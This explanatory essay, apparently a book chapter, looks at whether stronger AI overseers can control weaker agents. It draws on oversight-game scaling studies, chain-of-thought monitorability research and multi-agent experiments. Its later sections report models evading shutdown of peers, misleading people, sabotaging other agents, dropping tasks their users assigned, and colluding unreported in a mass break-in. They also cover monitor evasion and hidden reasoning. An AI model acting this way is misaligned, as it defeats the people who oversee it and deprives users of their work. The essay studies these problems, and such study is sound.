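Whether an agent can get round a safeguard depends partly on how capable it is compared with the overseer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured this by having language models play games in which one player, the Guard, oversees another, Houdini, which tries to deceive the Guard or escape from it. Its main aim was to find out how well weak AI systems can oversee stronger ones, since people may one day need such systems to help them oversee a superintelligence. But every model played both roles, so the results also bear on how well a strong overseer can control weaker agents.

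The study used fourteen models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to a version of GPT-4o. It measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377. All fourteen models are far less capable than the best models of late 2026.

### Four games

Mafia is a party game with five villagers and one secret Mafia member. Each night the Mafia removes a villager, and each day the players talk and then vote to remove a suspect. The villagers, who together are the Guard, win if they vote out the Mafia. The Mafia wins if it survives until only one villager is left.

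In Debate, two debaters argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds. The Guard then decides who is right, without seeing the source material. In Backdoor Code, Houdini adds a hidden flaw to a working program, and the Guard has to say whether the program contains one. In Wargames, Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays the company's monitor. Each month, both send a list of five actions to a third model, which decides what happens and who wins in the end.

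Each model gets two Elo ratings for each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. Elo ratings come from chess, and they turn a difference in points into a chance of winning. If *d* is the Guard's rating minus Houdini's, the Guard's chance of winning is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A lead of 400 points gives a player 10 to 1 odds of winning, and each further 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. Engels and colleagues chose the ratings that best fit the results of all the pairings.

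### A floor, a slope and a ceiling

They expected a model's rating in a game to depend on its general ability *g* in three stages:

- Up to some level *g*₁, the model can hardly play, and its rating stays at a floor.
- Between *g*₁ and a higher level *g*₂, its rating is the floor plus α(*g* − *g*₁). The slope α is the number of points it gains in the game for each point of general ability.
- From *g*₂ upwards, it can't play any better, and its rating stays at a ceiling.

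One experiment tested this idea on a simple counting game. Two players take turns counting upwards from 1, each saying between one and four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then ending each turn on 6, 11, 16 and 21. The models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings showed all three stages. The maximum rating was higher for the first player than for the second, because a first player that uses this strategy never loses.

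The patterns differed across the four oversight games. The last column of the table shows how often the overseer is likely to succeed if it starts 400 points behind in general ability.

| Game | What happens as general ability rises | Success from 400 points behind |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both ratings rise, the Guard's faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | The Guard's rating rises, the debaters' hardly changes | 51.7% |
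| Backdoor Code | Both ratings rise, Houdini's faster but from a lower start | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Both ratings rise, the Guard's faster | 9.4% |

Debate's much better result isn't directly comparable with those of the other three games, because a judge who guesses at random in Debate would be right half the time, while a player who moves at random in the others almost never wins.

In three of the games, intelligence helps the overseer more than it helps its opponent. Backdoor Code is the exception. More capable models produced more working backdoors, although these were no harder to detect. The Guards were ahead throughout the range studied, but if the trends continue, Houdini will overtake a Guard of equal ability.

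These patterns come from simplified games. The models tried to deceive because they were prompted to, and a model that became deceptive through training might be better at it. Chatbot Arena scores measure which answers people prefer, which is not quite the same as intelligence. The success rates are extrapolations, because the strongest and weakest models were only 274 points apart.

### Overseeing a stronger agent in steps

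The success rates in the table already assume that the overseer has help from nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees one that is slightly more capable. If this succeeds, the second model becomes the trusted overseer of a third, and so on up to the target.

Suppose the target is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, both slopes are 1, and the game gives the Guard a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability. An overseer that faces the target directly is 400 points behind in the game and wins 9 per cent of the time. If the gap is split into four steps of 200 points, each overseer is 200 points ahead and wins 76 per cent of the time. All four have to win, which happens 33 per cent of the time (0.76⁴). Splitting the same gap into five steps would lower this probability slightly, because the extra chance to fail outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps.

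Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best when the game favours neither side. For example, an overseer 400 points behind wins 9 per cent of the time in one step and 6 per cent of the time in two. In a forum post about the paper, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, they report that the chance of success in their games falls to almost zero once the gap in general ability exceeds about 1,000 points. Debate is an exception, since its success rate levels off at about 50 per cent, which a judge could achieve by guessing.

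The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that a model that has lost to its Guard can then be trusted as a Guard. If the first overseer misses a flaw in the second, the later steps depend on a model that may be working against its overseer. This is mainly a problem for people overseeing a superintelligence, or for a superintelligence building a successor. It matters less for the factory manager, which can oversee its drivers directly.

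People can also fail to oversee agents for a reason that has little to do with points. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants checked the work of coding agents. They tested the code and looked at its output, but when a defect caused no visible error, they didn't gather the evidence that would have revealed it. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied a lot. They were checking the wrong thing, like the language models in Xu's experiment. A more intelligent overseer would probably make this mistake less often.

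### The formula turned round

Engels and colleagues leave out the case in which the overseer is the stronger player, treating it as needing no oversight. That is the only case that matters for the factory manager, and the formula also applies to it. The last column of this table gives the number of contests after which the overseer has a 50% chance of having lost at least once.

| Overseer's lead in the game | Overseer wins | Overseer loses | Contests before an even chance of a loss |
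|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 1 in 11 | 7 |
| 800 | 99% | 1 in 101 | 70 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,001 | 690 |
| 1,600 | 99.99% | 1 in 10,001 | 6,900 |

Even a strong overseer needs effective methods of oversight. A manager that is 400 Elo points ahead has ten-to-one odds of winning each contest, a very large advantage in chess, yet it has about an even chance of losing at least once in seven contests. That risk is acceptable if a loss means some stolen steel, but not if it means that the research agent escapes with a copy of the manager.

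Engels and colleagues compare oversight with other dangerous technologies such as nuclear power, where American regulators require reactors to keep the frequency of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. An overseer needs a lead of about 1,600 points to hold its losses to 1 in 10,000 contests. That is a weaker standard than the reactor limit if there are many contests a year, and with 10,000 workers there could be thousands a day.

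The leads in the table are measured in the game's own rating. The lead in general ability needed to produce them depends on the slopes and on which side the rules favour. If the rules favour neither side and both slopes are 1, a 1,600-point lead in the game requires a 1,600-point lead in general ability, nearly six times the range across the models in the study. If both slopes are ½ instead, it requires a 3,200-point lead.

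A constant lead in general ability may not give a constant lead in the game. In Backdoor Code, Houdini gains more from each point of general ability than the Guard does. Suppose Houdini gains 1.5 points in the game and the Guard gains 1. If the manager (the Guard) and its research agent (Houdini) both improve by 100 points in general ability, the manager's lead in the game shrinks by 50. The manager would have to improve faster than the agent just to stay as safe as before. In a game like Mafia, where the Guard gains more from each point, the manager's lead would grow instead.

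The Elo formula is also an assumption. It treats skill as a single number, so if A beats B ten times for each loss, and B beats C equally often, A should beat C a hundred times for each loss. This may fail when a weak agent knows one trick that works on everybody. The formula is hard to check at the extremes too, because an overseer would have to win about 30,000 contests in a row before anyone could be 95 per cent confident that it loses less than once in 10,000. Nobody has measured the figures for 800 points and above, so they are only guides to how much a lead might be worth.

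### Why the lead may stop growing

Under the formula, every additional point of lead helps the manager. But the lead is the manager's rating minus the agent's, and the manager's rating can't rise above the ceiling, so the manager may be unable to gain more points.

Suppose the best possible Guard in some game has a rating of 1,500, and a driver plays the game at 900. A manager playing Guard can lead by at most 600 points, so it will lose about one contest in 33 however intelligent it becomes. It could reach a lead of 1,600 only by making the driver 1,000 points worse. The driver might reach its lowest possible rating before that, or become too incapable to drive.

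In the counting game, a driver that moves first and has learned to say 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21 beats even a superintelligent manager every time. The manager's greater intelligence helps only while the driver still makes mistakes.

Nobody knows how high the ceilings are in real oversight, but the limits in the section on what an overseer can't find out suggest where some of them come from. In that section's truck example, a manager that knows only whether a truck was late can't be right more than 60 per cent of the time. A 60 per cent chance of winning is equivalent to a lead of about 70 Elo points. The undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues are worse, because no efficient test can find them, so improving the Guard doesn't help.

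The manager can often raise the ceiling by collecting better evidence, for example by weighing the steel at both ends of the trip. It can also lower the driver's rating without making the driver less intelligent, for example by taking away its keys to the loading bay. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* recommends oversight games in which the Guard starts with an advantage and gains more from additional intelligence than Houdini does. People can follow this advice too, but a superintelligence that builds both the factory and the workers has unusual freedom to choose the rules, and can make sure that it moves first.

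### Tests with a stronger overseer

Few experiments have measured how well a clearly stronger overseer governs a weaker agent, because researchers worry about the opposite case, where the overseer is weaker than the agent.

Engels and colleagues ran some of these tests but gave them little attention. All fourteen models played Mafia and Backdoor Code, which gives 196 pairings of Guard and Houdini in each game, and in 91 of these the Guard was the more capable model. An appendix charts the win rates of all the pairings. But the main comparison of Guards always uses GPT-4o, the strongest model, as Houdini, so no Guard in it is stronger than its opponent. The other pairings contribute to the fitted ratings, which show that Guards improve with general ability in all four games. This is good evidence that intelligence helps an overseer. However, the largest lead available was 274 points of general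 ability, which is much smaller than the gap between a superintelligence and a driver. With slopes of 1 and neutral rules, a Guard with that lead would win about 83 per cent of the time.

A more recent experiment, *Interactive Monitoring* (2026), varied the overseer's ability in a more realistic setting. A monitor questions an agent about its behaviour while the agent works, and success is measured by how rarely the agent completes an unwanted side task. Three models served as monitors, some stronger and some weaker than the agents they questioned. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 157.6, Gemini 3 Flash 152.3 and GPT-4.1-mini 134.3.

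On the ten tasks that allowed a direct comparison, agents under intensive questioning completed fewer side tasks than agents that merely expected oversight. This was true with all three monitors, but the reduction was larger with the two more capable ones, which supports the reply that a stronger overseer controls better. But an overseer doesn't have to be stronger than the agent to be useful, because the estimates showed a reduction in all six pairings in which the monitor scored below the agent. Ten tasks is a small sample. The monitors also differed in what they asked and how often, so factors other than general ability may have contributed to the difference between them.

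A strong overseer also needs to know how far it can trust a weak agent's reports. *CURA* (2026), a paper on monitoring agents that operate computers, compares two agents on the same 361 tasks. The stronger one, qwen3.7-plus, solved 290. It claimed success 331 times and was right 80.7 per cent of the time. The weaker one, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, solved 113. It claimed success 214 times and was right only 44.9 per cent of the time, so an overseer that believed these claims would be wrong more often than right.

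But the weaker agent also reported failure 142 times, whereas the stronger one never did. These reports were much more reliable. The weaker agent solved only 17 tasks without claiming success, so at most 17 of its 142 reports of failure can have been wrong. The manager could believe a weak agent when it reports failure and check its work when it reports success. The comparison covers only two agents, which differ in more than ability, so other weak agents may not admit failure as readily. Still, it suggests that an overseer more capable than its agents would have to check their work. A weak agent makes more mistakes, and this one took 2.8 times as many steps as the stronger agent, all of which someone might have to review.

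### Shared blind spots

A stronger overseer may miss a weak agent's mistakes if it would have made the same ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* by measuring how much models' mistakes overlap.

Counting how often two models agree isn't enough, because two good models agree often just by being right. If each is right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81 per cent of questions and both are wrong on 1 per cent, so they match on 82 per cent by chance. An older measure, error consistency, gives the excess over chance as a share of the largest possible excess:

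*k* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models actually match on 91 per cent of questions, *k* is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. It is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always match. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the probability each model gives to each answer.

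The researchers then had nine models mark other models' answers to 8,707 hard questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. This is partly because good models resemble good judges, but similarity and marks were still correlated, at between 0.35 and 0.65, after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

In one of their examples, a much stronger overseer, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct. The small model was right only 41 per cent of the time on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. The judge marked fewer answers, 67 per cent, as correct for Llama-3.1-70B, a model from a different family that was right 51 per cent of the time. It therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order, although it was far larger than Qwen2.5-7B.

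Suppose a worker makes a mistake in 10 per cent of its jobs, and its manager makes a mistake in 2 per cent when checking the same jobs. If their mistakes are independent, the manager overlooks 2 per cent of the worker's mistakes. If the manager's mistakes all fall on jobs that the worker also gets wrong, it overlooks 20 per cent of them. The manager is equally intelligent in both cases, but it overlooks ten times as many of the worker's mistakes in the second.

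A large capability gap should reduce a judge's bias toward models similar to itself. Similarity tended to affect small judges' scores more, while a model's real accuracy had more effect on the scores of capable judges. Goel and colleagues also expect less accurate models to be less similar to highly capable judges. But they found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved, so a manager that wants research agents nearly as capable as itself may still have this bias.

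If an AI manager makes its workers by copying parts of itself, they are more likely to share its goals, but also its blind spots. Inspectors with a different design could look for mistakes the manager can't see, provided they didn't learn from the same data.

Differences between models also help weak overseers. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker models. Across twelve pairs, the strong model gained more when it differed more from its weak supervisor, apparently because the supervisor knew things the strong model didn't. The experiment was about training a stronger model, so it provides little evidence about how well a strong overseer catches a weak agent's mistakes.

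### Reasoning that nobody writes down

The largest body of recent evidence on oversight concerns agents' chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act and that a monitor can read for signs of trouble. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one frontier model typically monitors another, so most of these findings are about overseers and agents of roughly similar ability.

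In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed at most 6-minute problems, approximately, in the institute's tests. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. They also evaded monitors more often than earlier models did in simulated tests where the monitor saw only their actions. The institute still finds monitors useful, but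 sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described models' poor control over their written reasoning as a reassuring limitation. By November, another OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), expected models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. The study found two causes. First, models that are better at predicting text, the skill taught in the first stage of training, can do more reasoning without writing it out, and some design changes have the same effect. Second, later training by trial and error, or on text that other models wrote, can give a model more control over what it writes. The researchers acknowledge that the amount of unwritten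 reasoning a model can do and its control over what it writes are both indirect measures of monitorability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the first cause and asks all the leading companies to publish their figures.

The trend at first looks encouraging for a superintelligence governing weaker agents. If capable models can reason without writing it down, less capable ones must write down more of their reasoning, and a monitor can read it. For example, a driver that can solve mathematics problems without writing only if they would take a student six minutes or less must write out its work on harder ones.

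But in these studies, how hard a model is to read depends on its own ability, not on how it compares with its overseer. The manager's workers are about as capable as a competent human. They are much weaker than a superintelligence, yet they may be able to do as much unwritten reasoning as today's best models, or more. Making the manager more intelligent wouldn't make the workers write down more of their reasoning. It would help only if the manager could read the workers' activations or infer their plans from what they do.

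The manager could also train its workers to make their written reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a final training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning carries information about its final output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to tailor its reasoning to one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, in one case because of training against a monitor, and all three became easier to monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning hadn't been degraded. The method requires access to a model's training, so the manager could use it on the workers it builds, but not on anything they build in secret.

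## What happens when today's AI models direct other models?

Several companies already run systems in which one AI model assigns work to others. These systems are the closest thing today to a designer with sub-agents, although the lead model is far from superintelligent. It chooses the other models' tasks and writes their instructions, but a company trained them, and the lead model can't change what they learned in training.

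### How a lead model delegates

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a post from June 2025, describes a system that answers research questions in six steps:

1. The lead agent reads the question and makes a plan. It saves the plan separately, because its working text holds only 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and anything beyond that may be lost.
2. It splits the question into subtasks. For each one it writes down the objective, the form the answer should take, the tools and sources to use, and where the subtask ends.
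3. It starts three to five sub-agents at once. Each searches the web, judges what it has found and searches again.
4. Each sub-agent condenses its findings into a report.
5. The lead combines the reports and, if something is missing, starts more sub-agents.
6. Another agent adds citations to the finished answer.

The lead can't see its sub-agents' work during the third and fourth steps. In the version Anthropic described, it waited for the whole group to finish, so it couldn't redirect a sub-agent that had misunderstood its task in the first minute. It then received only their reports. If a sub-agent reads forty web pages and returns half a page, the lead can't see what was left out. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early agents chose websites written to rank highly in search engines over better sources, such as academic papers. The lead might not be able to detect this from a confident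 summary.

A system in which Claude Opus 4 directed sub-agents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2 per cent better on Anthropic's internal tests than Opus 4 working alone. One test was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answer, while the single agent searched one company at a time and failed.

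Most of this gain probably came from doing more work. Anthropic's multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and single agents use about four times as many. On a public test of finding obscure information, token count alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. The result therefore supports the idea that a capable manager short of time can benefit from weaker workers, but it is much less informative about whether the manager controls them.

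### Does a stronger manager do better?

Few studies compare managers stronger than their workers with managers of equal ability. Liu (2026), in *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, did so using real bug reports from software projects. The worker was always GPT-5-mini, a cheap model that could read and edit the code. The manager could only exchange text with the worker. It assigned up to three exploration tasks at a time, read the worker's reports, wrote a plan, and either approved the worker's repair or sent it back with corrections. A repair counted as successful if it passed the project's own tests.

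| Arrangement | Solved, of 200 tasks | Solved, of a subset of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 directs GPT-5-mini | 62% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 works alone | 60% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 only reviews GPT-5-mini's work | 53% | – |
| GPT-5-mini works alone | 51% | 44% |
| GPT-5-mini directs GPT-5-mini | – | 42% |

On the subset of 50, the same worker solved 32 tasks under the stronger manager and 21 under an equally capable one. Liu concludes that a manager must be clearly more capable than the worker to help, and that otherwise it makes things worse. The first conclusion looks sound. The second rests on a difference of one task, 21 against 22, so it's safer to say that the equal manager added nothing. The stronger model used about 6,600 tokens per task as a manager, compared with 30,000 when it did the job itself.

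Reviewing finished work helped far less than planning it. Review alone raised the worker's score from 51 to 53 per cent, while the full arrangement raised it to 62 per cent. This is a little discouraging for an overseer that relies on inspection, though Liu's reviewer saw only the changes and a summary of the worker's actions, and couldn't run the code.

A stronger model can also help at the end of the process. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), a weak model attempted each problem several times, and a stronger model was generally better than the weak one at combining the attempts into one answer. On one test, the stronger model got more problems right than the weak model had solved at least once in eight attempts, so it must have solved some that the weak model got wrong every time.

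*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) varied the size of the lead model and its sub-agents separately. When a lead with 8 billion parameters reasoned step by step before acting, the size of the sub-agents made practically no difference. The team scored 23.0, 23.0 and 23.6 on a test for AI assistants with sub-agents of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. A lead four times as large brought moderate gains, but smaller than those from letting the 8-billion-parameter lead reason. If this holds more widely, the factory manager could keep its workers quite weak with little loss of performance, at least for jobs that it can plan well. However, these were low scores on one test, and nobody knows whether the pattern extends to a superintelligence.

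Giving one agent the title of manager does little by itself. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes teams of up to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Some teams had no assigned structure, some had fixed roles, and some had a chief executive whose orders the other agents were supposed to follow. All the games were bad, and the structure made little difference.

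The choice of model mattered more. Teams of 80 agents running older models proposed nearly a thousand changes to the shared code and abandoned most of them because they conflicted. Agents running two newer models avoided conflicts by rarely touching each other's files. Only agents running the newest model, Sonnet 5, worked on each other's files and still combined their changes successfully. Because the chief executive and its staff improved together, this result shows the effect of overall capability, not of a capability gap between them.

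All these experiments measure how much a team gets done. The workers had no known reason to resist the manager, so higher output does not show that a manager could control a worker with different goals.

### Unclear instructions

Many failures start with the manager's orders. Anthropic at first let its lead agent write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent researched the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early lead agents also started 50 sub-agents for simple questions. One of Liu's managers produced 317 exploration tasks for a single bug and crashed the system.

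People fixed most of these problems by writing rules. Anthropic told its lead model to use one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison and more than ten only for complex research. Liu capped the number of tasks at three. People therefore still do a good part of the managing in these systems, which makes the lead models look more competent than they are.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines why teams of agents often did barely better than a single agent. Six experts studied seven popular systems working on more than 200 tasks. The paper sorts the failures into 14 kinds under three headings: poor specification, poor coordination between agents, and poor checking of results. Improving the design while keeping the same model eliminated some of the failures.

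A larger capability gap should fix much of this if it comes from a smarter manager. A manager far more intelligent than Claude Opus 4 would see that "the semiconductor shortage" is ambiguous, and wouldn't need a rule against starting 50 agents. But if the gap is large because the workers are less capable, they'll misread more of the instructions, and the manager will have to spell out more cases in advance.

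The manager also can't write instructions about things it doesn't know. When Liu made the worker follow the plan strictly from the start, the worker failed wherever the manager had guessed wrong about code it hadn't seen. When the worker was free throughout, it drifted away from good plans. The best method was to give the worker some freedom on its first attempt and strict orders after that, because the manager learned from the first attempt what the code was like. Similarly, the factory manager could let a driver find its own way once and then fix the route. This is a poor idea for a task where the first mistake could be fatal, though it is fine for moving steel.

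### Unchecked reports

The closest test of a manager reading its sub-agents' reports comes from Anthropic's study of agent teams. An agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which of several routes to take. Four scripted scouts each reported part of the truth, but one lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent, while the far more capable Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent.

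So a more intelligent reader catches more false reports, as the reply about weaker agents requires. But it could catch them only because the scouts' reports overlapped, so that a lie eventually contradicted something true. With a single scout for each route, there would have been no contradictions to notice. Anthropic's research system is designed to prevent this overlap, since two sub-agents that investigate the same thing waste tokens. A lead agent that suspected its sub-agents of lying would benefit from some of that duplication. Assigning two agents instead of one to every tenth job would increase token use by only a tenth.

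Honest reports can also mislead. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew facts the others didn't, and these favoured the right one. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models only 17 to 36 per cent. When groups chose wrongly, the agents had either not mentioned decisive facts or not insisted on them once the group began to agree.

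These groups had no manager, but the finding matters for one. A driver may know that a bridge has started to creak but leave it out of a report about delivery times, so the manager can't take it into account. A worker has to be fairly intelligent to recognise which of the facts it knows is important. Widening the gap by making the manager more capable would lead it to ask better questions, but widening it by making the workers less capable might leave the manager worse informed.

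### A manager with its subordinate's faults

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put one AI agent in charge of another in a small but real business. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claudius worked alone and lost money, partly because it gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. For the second phase, Anthropic upgraded Claudius to newer models, gave it better tools and added a manager agent called Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets and told Claudius to submit reports and get its approval for every financial decision.

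With Cash as manager, Claudius gave about 80 per cent fewer discounts and half as many free items. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many, or more than 800. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it. The shop did start to make money, but Anthropic suspects that it did so despite Cash's management.

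Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, and the two agents had much the same weaknesses. When an engineer proposed a contract fixing the price of a large quantity of onions for January, neither agent objected, and Cash called the idea brilliant. An employee then told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. On some nights the agents messaged each other until morning about "eternal transcendence". Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* later tested the shop in their own newsroom. According to a first-hand account in To Vima, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5, and the journalists staged a successful boardroom coup against Cash.

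Following a procedure did help Claudius. Its quotes became more realistic when Anthropic made it look up prices and delivery times before answering customers. A separate agent that made custom clothing also did well, perhaps because its role was clearly distinct. Neither change required a more intelligent manager. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs has since given lead agents whole businesses to run, with sub-agents for purchasing, logistics and customers. The lead agent at its café advertised for a barista, held the phone interviews and made the offers.

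A smarter Cash would probably have known about the onion law, but it might have been no stricter with customers. Anthropic traces many of the agents' mistakes to their training to be helpful, and a more intelligent model with the same training may be just as eager to please. Making a supervisor more capable than its agents corrects ignorance more reliably than it corrects a disposition they share. This is a practical example of the shared blind spots that Goel and colleagues measured in AI judges.

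Workers also behave alike. In one of Anthropic's game-building teams, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents sharing a queue for computing jobs all decided to request a place many times a second. One run ended with 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs.

Better organisation can reduce this problem even when all the agents are equally capable. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, gave 23 very hard mathematics problems to agents built on one model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Agents working independently solved 8 problems, and a team of four solved 13. The researchers had noticed that agents tend to settle on one line of reasoning, so they designed an organisation that works in phases, explores alternatives and has a team check each promising answer. It solved 18. In other tests, whether the same ten agents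 worked in separate teams or as one group changed the results by up to 13 percentage points, and the better choice depended on the task.

With only 23 problems, the exact figures could easily shift. People also designed that organisation from research on human management, and a superintelligence could presumably find better ones. It would have a lot to work out, because the existing direct evidence on such teams is contradictory, according to *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), which compares a manager that can send work back with one that can only comment.

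### Conflicting goals

So far the agents have wanted roughly what their managers wanted. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives its agents a reason to want something different. Each of five agents receives 20 tokens, a kind of money, every round and can put any number of them into a shared pool. The pool grows by 60 per cent, and all five share it equally. If everyone gives everything, each ends up with 32. An agent that gives nothing while the others give everything ends up with 45.6, so it gains 13.6 by cheating.

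In some groups, one agent is a manager that sees how much each of the others contributed and can spend up to ten tokens on fines. Each token spent takes three from the offender, so five are enough to make cheating unprofitable. Without a manager, a group of Grok 3 agents contributed something only 16 per cent of the time, and a group of Qwen Plus agents never did. With a manager, Grok contributed every time. Qwen contributed 56 to 76 per cent of the time but kept breaking its promises.

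Seyedin and colleagues credit the manager with the rise in cooperation, but the managed groups could also talk to each other, while the comparison groups could not. In a separate experiment, talking without a manager raised cooperation to 95 per cent for Grok and 62 per cent for Qwen. Mixed groups give a cleaner comparison because they could talk with or without a manager. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Qwen, and by half a point in the one that didn't. Enforcement therefore worked on the agents that needed it, but its effect was smaller than the headline figures suggest.

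The manager needed no special intelligence for this, because it saw every contribution and could punish immediately. Few real jobs let a manager see so much. The managers also needed watching. When the post came with a salary, five of the six models began offering other agents private favours in return for votes.

Some conflicts between agents arise from their orders. Anthropic's researchers told three copies of a model to convert the same program, each into a different language, without telling them about one another. The agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work and in many runs locked each other out of the system. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had shut out the rest.

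One manager that knew all three orders would have seen the clash before it started, so a larger gap should prevent this kind of conflict. The truces also have a drawback for whoever gave the orders. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers gave up the job their users had assigned. A factory manager might be glad that its workers had stopped fighting but not want them to decide among themselves which of its instructions to drop.

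Other conflicts come from goals that nobody assigned. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight leading models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, in situations where their task would lead to another model being shut down. The models were not told to protect it, and knew only that it existed and how it had behaved towards them. All eight sometimes acted to save it, for example by giving misleading information, disabling the shutdown or trying to copy the other model to safety. They did so even for a model that had been uncooperative, and more often for one that had been helpful, at rates of up to 99 per cent. This may not be a special loyalty to other models, since they also shield human colleagues who face dismissal.

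This affects a manager in two ways. First, if it uses some agents to grade others, the graders may pass workers that deserve to fail. The manager can catch this by regrading a sample, and a more capable manager will be better at it. Second, the reply about weaker agents depends on the manager replacing a bad worker once it finds one. If the manager is itself a model that is reluctant to shut down a colleague, it may see the theft and still keep the driver on, and more intelligence wouldn't necessarily change that.

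The largest known case had no appointed manager. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI cybersecurity test in which tens of thousands of agents were supposed to work alone. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They formed a hierarchy. The agent that had created the board was running out of computing budget, so it passed its work to a successor with more, which assigned jobs to the others. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the group, and about 700 joined the attack.

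Many of the agents recognised that the attack lay outside their task. Yet investigators found only a handful that considered telling OpenAI, and none that did. Either the agents had little inclination to report the attack, or each one's silence encouraged the others to stay silent. The investigators may have missed something, because the outside team studied only a small part of the episode and relied on AI agents that sometimes overlooked evidence. Still, a manager shouldn't expect its workers to expose a plot just because there are many of them. A more intelligent overseer might have found the message board sooner, but it would have had to do so without the agents' help.
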